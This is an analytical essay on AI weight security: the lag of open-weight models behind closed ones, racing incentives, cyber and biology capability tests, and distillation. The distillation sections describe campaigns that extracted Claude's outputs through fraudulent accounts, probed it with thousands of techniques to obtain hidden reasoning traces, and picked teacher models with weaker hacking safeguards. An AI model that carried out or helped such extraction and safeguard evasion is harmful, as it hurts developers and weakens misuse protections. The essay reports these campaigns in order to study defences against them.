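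Each company's arithmetic is correct, but it treats the other's poor security as fixed when the other chose it by the same reasoning. That calculation is right for a company that cannot influence its rival. A legislator who can bind both should instead compare the outcome if both adopt the measure with the outcome if neither does. Google's security exception uses the calculation suited to a single company.

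A similar circle can form between open and closed developers. Google may relax its security if comparable public models have less. Tse and colleagues advise open-weight developers to match their precautions to how a release compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the closed ones, standard evaluations for models that equal them, and lighter measures for models well below them. Each developer could therefore cite the other's model as a reason to take fewer precautions, the closed developer in guarding its weights and the open-weight developer in publishing them.

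The two comparisons are not equally good, because an attacker can get a closed model without its safeguards only if someone steals it. Tse and colleagues partly account for this difference. They say that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, and that developers should judge it by the worst a skilled user could make it do.

Another problem with comparing new models to existing ones is that the baseline shifts with each release. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, every step looks small, but after twenty releases the danger has multiplied by about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the fable of the frog that fails to notice the water slowly coming to a boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the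 baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It recommends using other baselines as well, and describes studies that measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could find by searching the internet.

A developer can use a fixed baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous, and the formula to work out how much of that danger security would prevent, given what else is available. If it relies only on the formula, it can conclude that none of the industry's models needs protection, even as all of them become more dangerous.

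### Security that takes longer to build than a lead lasts

Developers can adopt some measures within weeks, but protection against the strongest attackers takes years. Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) described a cross-industry group of about 40 people working to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and connections with mathematically proven security. Bengio and colleagues say that closing the industry's security gaps will take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities, though some improvements could come fairly quickly.

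So today's model is the wrong basis for deciding on such measures. If a secure data centre takes two years to build and the current model has a six-month lead, the data centre will be finished too late to protect that lead. A developer that entered only its current model into the formula would calculate zero benefit every time, however valuable its later models became.

The calculation should cover the models that will exist once the measure is ready. Suppose a developer will release its first model worth protecting in two years and another every six months after that, each with 12 units at stake. If it starts building the data centre now, the centre will be ready for the first of these models. If it waits until that model appears, four models will go unprotected before the centre opens, for a loss of 48 units. Even if the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its models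 will become this dangerous, the expected loss from waiting is 12 units.

Uncertainty about future leads is a reason both for and against investing in stronger security now. If open-weight models catch up completely, the developer will have paid for a secure data centre it does not need, but it can decide later which models to put there. Brundage treats whether some weights are worth protecting as a separate question from whether to develop the technology to protect any. A developer that is right to give today's model modest security can therefore still be wrong to postpone work on something stronger.

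### Whether better security would speed up the race

All of this assumes that preventing theft does not make anything else worse. Some people doubt that, because security also makes being ahead more valuable. Peter Jordan argued this in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it existed, nobody could profit from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build an extremely capable AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong incentive to race. Each improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive.

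The objection adds a term to the formula for harm the measure causes. If a measure prevents 12 units of harm but speeds up a dangerous race enough to cause 15, it does more harm than good.

A formal model lends the objection some support. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three developers that approach extremely capable AI. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what all three have at stake. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

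> Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that set the same pace for all three, it would be only r, or 0.25%, because nobody could get ahead.

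Gan fits these values to an illustrative scenario in which racing developers spend half their computing power on making models more capable and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving κ reduces that share to 8% and the risk to 49%. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, and the risk would be about 6%. The model does not include theft, but if weak security makes a head start less decisive, as Jordan's argument implies, the effect should resemble that of a lower κ.

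Theft differs from publication in ways that weaken this inference. Gan notes that a delay before publication restores some of the advantage of being first, that research kept private gives developers a reason to speed up again, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals. A thief typically gets the weights some time after the developer has them, shares them with nobody, and may itself be a foreign rival. Theft could also bring another competitor to the frontier, which worsens the race in the same model. With four developers instead of three, each devotes as much computing power to capability research as the model allows, and the risk rises to 81%.

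The deterrent effect also depends on developers expecting theft, because a theft they do not foresee will not slow them down. Jordan points out that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in one funding round despite security that state attackers could almost certainly defeat, which is hard to explain if insecurity discourages investment. Investors may think that a stolen model would do little damage to sales, since a thief cannot easily sell it openly to businesses, or they may not think about theft at all. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or technical secrets was among the most common events in its simulated AI races. Theft often surprised players late in the game, when they learned that their earlier efforts might have been for nothing.

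Another argument for security is that a secure lead gives its holder time. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead does little good if a rival can erase that lead overnight. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft by a major adversary could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how a lead could allow restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and moving ahead of that knowledge creates a risk of disaster for both. When the danger is high enough, one possible outcome is that the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause when they are slightly beyond what is safe but race when they are far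 beyond it. If a theft put the firms level when they were far beyond what is safe, it could turn the leader's pause into a race. A lead does not guarantee restraint, though, because both firms race when the danger is low.

Better security could make a lagging company or country take more risks, because it preserves the leader's advantage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. This is evidence for the racing objection, but it comes from people playing a simplified game, and they also responded to whether their opponent had been playing safely.

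Security might also intensify a race by hiding how far each side has got. A government that can steal its rival's model knows what the rival has. Without that knowledge, it may fear the worst and speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), both firms race until disaster if they have too little trust in each other's rationality, even when each can see at once whether the other has stopped.

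The information that matters in these models is how capable the rival is and whether it has stopped, and a government could learn both without possessing the weights. Developers could publish test results, admit inspectors, or let rivals query their models through an API. These arrangements require confirming that the model shown is the developer's strongest, which is difficult. But a thief can't be sure of having found the strongest model either, and theft also gives the thief a working copy.

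The racing objection applies mainly to thieves who could compete with the developer, above all rival states, and so to the higher security levels. A criminal group that wants a model to commit fraud or build a weapon isn't competing for the lead, so stopping it gives nobody much more reason to race. Jordan accepts that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

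## How close open-weight models are to the best closed ones

The last term in the formula, the number of months until a substitute matches a guarded model, is the easiest to measure. Government institutes, research groups and bloggers all publish estimates of it for open-weight models. The 2026 estimates vary from a little over two months to eight, mostly because people measured different things.

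### Months behind and points behind

Most estimates start from an open-weight model and look back to when closed models did as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Its lag was 3.4 months, measured from GPT-5.4. But the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag gives the age of the models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach 60.

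Developers release models every few weeks or months, so an open model's score usually falls between those of two closed ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the closed model just below makes the lag look too long, while counting from the one just above makes it look too short. The rule yaroslavvb uses makes the lag look too short in this way. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each group of models and measure the distance between the curves.

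The alternative is to compare scores on a single date. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported scores of 54 for the two best open-weight models and 60 for GPT-5.5. That six-point gap shows which model is ahead but not how long the lead will last. Scores from different months also may not be comparable. GLM-5.2 was probably a better model than Kimi K2.6, but it scored 51 in June while Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, likely because Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between.

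The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows until the next release. If open-weight models come out every three months, each four months behind the best closed model, then the best one available is almost seven months behind on the day before a release, and five and a half months behind on average. The wait for weights is a little longer for a model like GLM-5.3, whose weights came out after its API.

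### From ten months to about four

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and in October 2025 it published an average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated that estimate in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual Chinese models. It estimated the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro from benchmarks in five domains (CAISI, 2026). Two months later, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with earlier American ones. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that infers a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are.

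Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The newest estimate is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Date | Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (the peak) |
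| October 2025 | Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson, Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 2.2 to 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, task length | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

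The lag peaked around the end of 2024 and then clearly fell. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, within weeks of the peak. Since October 2025 the lag has shown no obvious trend, though Epoch AI's figure rose slightly.

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, the day Raschka later published his estimate of 93 days. Dborin did not take the extrapolation seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and averaged the results, the lag had stayed almost level throughout, at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding.

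CAISI's estimates of the lag are the longest of those from 2026, and the detailed scores comparing GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggest why.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to well-known public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
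| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser's code | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score near the maximum on the first two benchmarks, so their scores can't differ much. The gap is much wider on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no developer can have trained on it. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Estimates based on public tests, or on tests where models already score near the maximum, will therefore tend to make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

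CAISI ran the capability tests with the closed models' outer layer of safeguards switched off. That comparison is more relevant to weight security, since a thief would not run the developer's filters.

A lag of a few months can mean a substantial difference in what a model can do. According to Mozilla, a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the best closed model can complete half of all tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open model can complete half of those that take about seven hours. An attacker may not notice the difference on tasks shorter than seven hours.

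The attacker can also choose the closest substitute. Raschka puts Ergo, which Amazon released as an open-weight model in December 2026, 177 days behind the best closed models. Ergo's release doesn't affect the capability lead while Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, because Kimi is only 93 days behind.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026, changed opinions more than any other release. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than recent flagship models from DeepSeek and Z.AI. Moonshot opened the model to users on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. TechInformed reports that the weights came with a custom licence, which will not deter criminals from using them.

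K3 came very close to the frontier on general tests. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports its rankings on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text and placed above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been a frontier model a few weeks earlier. It came first in front-end coding, ahead of Sol and Fable 5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* adds that it came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot also published its own results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

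Some observers concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly closed the gap. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought the benchmarks flattered K3 and expected it to do worse in practice, because Moonshot had tested it at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than comparable tests of Fable or Sol. He also thought Moonshot had partly distilled K3 from other models. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that a lag of a given length covers more progress than it used to.

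K3 is free to download but not cheap to run. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes, so K3 would need about 20 H200s, or ten if the operator compressed each parameter to half a byte. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent that much hardware by the hour. An amateur working alone would more likely have to use a hosting service, which could monitor requests and close the account.

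Amateurs with their own equipment have to wait longer for a substitute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. But a stolen frontier model would probably need as much hardware as K3, so K3's hardware requirement is no reason for an amateur to steal one instead.

In October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, as 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Artificial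 Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. He wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before.

Second place on the Intelligence Index is consistent with Raschka's 93-day lag, because a model can outrank nearly all its current rivals when it has only just reached a level that one of them passed three months earlier.

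### Hacking

General benchmarks are a poor measure of how much harm a model could help someone do. The best evidence on hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst could do some of the tasks, while others normally take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

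AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI concludes that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. This may slightly overstate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

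Sources disagree on whether open models are further behind closed ones in hacking or in general capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found the reverse, with a lag of four months overall and six to seven months in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases the hacking figure on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

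Part of the disagreement may be about timing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2's four-month lag is measured against models from before those jumps, and a lag measured this way can stay short while the newest closed models pull further ahead. AISI warns that the GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

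Tests of K3 support this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given the flawed code and its repair, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

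The difference was greatest in the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times. The network had no defenders and contained a planted route through it, so even a complete success shows only that a model can attack small, poorly defended systems.

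Security researchers did, however, find GLM-5.2 as good as Anthropic's Mythos model in some bug-finding scenarios, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That is compatible with the government results, because finding a flaw is a different task from building a working attack on it. An attacker who needs a model only to find candidate flaws would gain less from stolen weights than one who also needs it to exploit them.

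An open model can also be dangerous while it is well behind the best closed ones. In another report listed on Epoch AI's page, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to do this doesn't need to wait for an open model to match the frontier, because the free model is already good enough.

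### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other capabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks that could serve harmful ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the tasks and was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

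CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it does not show whether GLM-5.2 could substitute for a model capable of giving correct instructions.

GLM-5.2 scores within two points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in which biology is one of three subjects, but that doesn't show it would be nearly as useful to someone making a biological weapon. That person would need help with months of laboratory work and with the mistakes made along the way, and multiple-choice tests would miss any advantage a stolen model had there. The lead in biology could therefore be anywhere from negligible to considerable. A developer that relaxed its security because of general benchmarks would be guessing about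 the harm that most safety frameworks put first.

### The dispute of July 2026

K3 was released while American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In response, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and more than a hundred others signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Anthropic did not sign. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried", since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open models.

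Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. As a counterexample, he said a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to roll out. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

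Amodei's greater worry was that an authoritarian government might build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that it would be irrelevant whether the government then published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. To counter this threat, he proposed tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He did not extend the argument to weight security in his reply, but a government trying to overtake the frontier gains little from an open model that is months behind it. Open releases therefore give the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop a weak substitute for stealing frontier weights.

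Scott Alexander took a more relaxed view in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He put the closed models' lead at about six months, said it had held for several years, and expected it to continue. On AI takeover, he argued that if companies learn to make closed models trustworthy while open ones remain dangerous, the trustworthy models will always be six months ahead and can use that time to warn people and help prepare a defence. AISI similarly says of hacking that the lead gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short period to fix their systems.

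Alexander and AISI both treat the lead as time for defenders to prepare, and assume that attackers don't have the closed weights in the meantime. They were writing about open releases, but their reasoning also supports securing weights, because a thief who steals a model in its first week has it for nearly all of that time.

On the misuse of open models, Alexander makes an argument that does not depend on the six months. He thinks that AI will make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more so, and that governments will clamp down after the first small disaster. The best counterargument, as he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress fast, so nobody may attempt an attack early enough for it to serve as a warning. If he is right about the clampdown, open-weight models may not remain a substitute for long. People would keep the copies they had already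 downloaded, but without newer releases these would fall further behind each new closed model. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban by September and declined it.

### Which weights are still worth stealing

When an open-weight model matches a closed one on the tasks a thief cares about, most of the reason to steal the closed model is gone. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.2 matched it overall six months later, and K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, so anyone who wants that level of capability can download it. Claude Opus 4.6 has also lost much of its value to a thief, at least for short hacking tasks.

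K3 outranks Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena and on most of Moonshot's benchmarks, so by a general comparison Opus 4.8's weights have been superseded. But Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 32% for K3 in the joint assessment. The real difference is probably a little larger, because the two runs differ slightly and GLM-5.2 scored higher in the one that included K3. A developer that applied the European Union's exemption by general ability could therefore stop guarding a model that was still better at building attacks than any model people could download.

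The newest closed models are still well worth stealing. In July, the best of them could take full control of the target in about half of the ExploitBench cases. K3 could not do it in any, so it was no substitute for attackers who needed that ability.

For models in between, the answer can depend on which credible published estimate of the lead a developer uses. The security measure in the earlier worked example costs 8 units and prevents 2 units of harm for every month of lead, so it breaks even at four months. With Raschka's 93 days, it would prevent about 6 units of harm and not be worth its cost. With the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would prevent 16 units and be worth it.

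Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If that worked, the strongest open model overall may be less useful to a hacker than the one it replaced. Developers therefore need to test each open release directly on the dangerous tasks before they relax protection for an older model, rather than assume that a newer open model is a better substitute.

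## How distillation copies a model through its public interface

Open-weight releases and distillation overlap because a developer may train an open-weight model partly on the outputs of the closed models it is trying to catch up with. thezvi suspected that Kimi K3 was trained this way, and three US agencies have since alleged it. How well distillation can substitute for stolen weights depends partly on what an API returns, which is mostly text, and on what the distiller must already have.

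Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce another company's model without permission. The training works the same way in both cases.

### From prompts to a trained student

The distiller first decides what the student should get better at, then gathers prompts that make the teacher do it. A random mix of prompts would mostly produce answers the student can already give. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt, similar to ones the company had seen many times, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds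 of coordinated accounts.

Prompts can also come from real users, whose requests are useful because they resemble the work that people will later ask the student to do. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to generate training data. Over ten days, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

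Next the distiller collects the teacher's replies and discards many of them because they are wrong, are refusals, or repeat what is already in the collection. A filter can check code by running it against tests, and mathematics by comparing the result with a known solution. Filtering can make the training set better than the teacher's average work. If the teacher solves a hard problem in three attempts out of ten and the distiller keeps only those three, the student trains only on correct solutions to that problem.

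The student then trains on what remains. The distiller tests it on fresh tasks, finds where it still does badly, and writes more prompts for those areas. When a better teacher becomes available, the distiller can start the cycle again. Anthropic reported that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was in the middle of a campaign when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

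### Matching probabilities and matching text

A teacher's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more. Let p(v | c) be the probability it gives to token v after context c, meaning the prompt and the reply so far, and let q(v | c) be the student's. A distiller who can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

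> L(KL) = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log [ p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ) ]

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer one over the positions t in the reply. The total is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

A distiller who has only the teacher's text can instead maximise the likelihood of that text, which means making the tokens the teacher chose as probable as possible for the student. That is the same as minimising

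> L(text) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t. Developers use this objective to train on any text, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Suppose that at one position the teacher gives "fast" a probability of 70%, "quick" 20% and "rapid" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The KL divergence is 0.184 (using natural logarithms), and minimising it corrects all three probabilities at once. The teacher's text contains only the word it sampled. One time in ten that word is "rapid", and training on it then raises the student's probability for "rapid", which is already too high.

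Over many replies these errors cancel out. L(text) averages 0.986 in this example, the sum of the KL divergence (0.184) and the teacher's own randomness (0.802). Changing the student affects only the KL divergence, so both objectives eventually lead to the same student if the distiller keeps every reply, but training on the text alone takes many more examples.

An API usually permits only the second objective because it returns only text. Few customers want the full probabilities, and a 1,000-token reply from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary would include 100 million of them. Some APIs have offered the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which allows a partial version of the first objective. Developers have a reason to restrict even those, because such outputs helped researchers recover part of the weights of several OpenAI models.

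Different vocabularies are another obstacle. The KL formula compares the two models token by token, but models from different companies usually divide text into different tokens. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem, because the student can divide the text into its own tokens. The first objective is therefore most practical for a developer distilling its own model, or for someone who has downloaded or stolen the teacher's weights.

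### Reasoning traces and grades

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer to a competition mathematics problem is 204, a student trained on the answer alone gets about one token of text, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. The reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, showing which approach the teacher tried, where it went wrong and what it tried next. L(text) has a term for each of those tokens, so the student gets a correction at each step. Many of the steps, unlike the answer, will also be useful in other problems.

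Developers therefore try to keep the full reasoning traces private. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and distillers have worked hard to get more. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it is still useful training text if the steps are sound.

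Later campaigns tried to extract the original reasoning traces. Anthropic reports that one developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it in training Qwen versions 3.5 to 3.7.

A teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several replies to a prompt, the teacher scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In symbols, training maximises

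> E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from the student

where r(x, y) is the teacher's score for reply y to prompt x. Imitation trains the student only on situations that the teacher got into. Grading covers the student's own attempts, including the mistakes that the teacher would never have made. DeepSeek used Claude in this way, according to Anthropic, by asking it to mark work against a list of criteria.

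When a distiller has the teacher model score outputs, each score takes only a few tokens, so the amount of text collected can understate how much the teacher helped. The same is true when the teacher writes the training tasks. Z.AI, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, judge model outputs, and clean up reasoning transcripts that Z.AI had already collected.

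One campaign used two teacher models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the top model of another American developer. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles, had the other developer's model solve them, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says Z.AI first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards against hacking, then chose these two models because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

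### The campaigns against Claude

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their models in coordinated campaigns, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

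| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
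| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies named in February, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax made about four-fifths. The September counts add up to roughly 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

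Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers mostly reached it through resellers, which run large networks of accounts under false identities and sometimes use stolen payment cards or API keys. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from outside vendors. A company can therefore distil a model without sending it any requests, and the model's owner would miss this when counting suspicious traffic.

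Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the records are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses it in the same post to argue for tighter chip export controls. But a service provider is well placed to see fake accounts and their traffic, although it is harder to observe from outside what the distillers did with the text afterwards.

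### The allegation against Alibaba

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public in June, when reporters saw a letter the company had written to American politicians. Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. It attributed the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. The operators targeted Claude's abilities in software engineering and the kind of reasoning agents need, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

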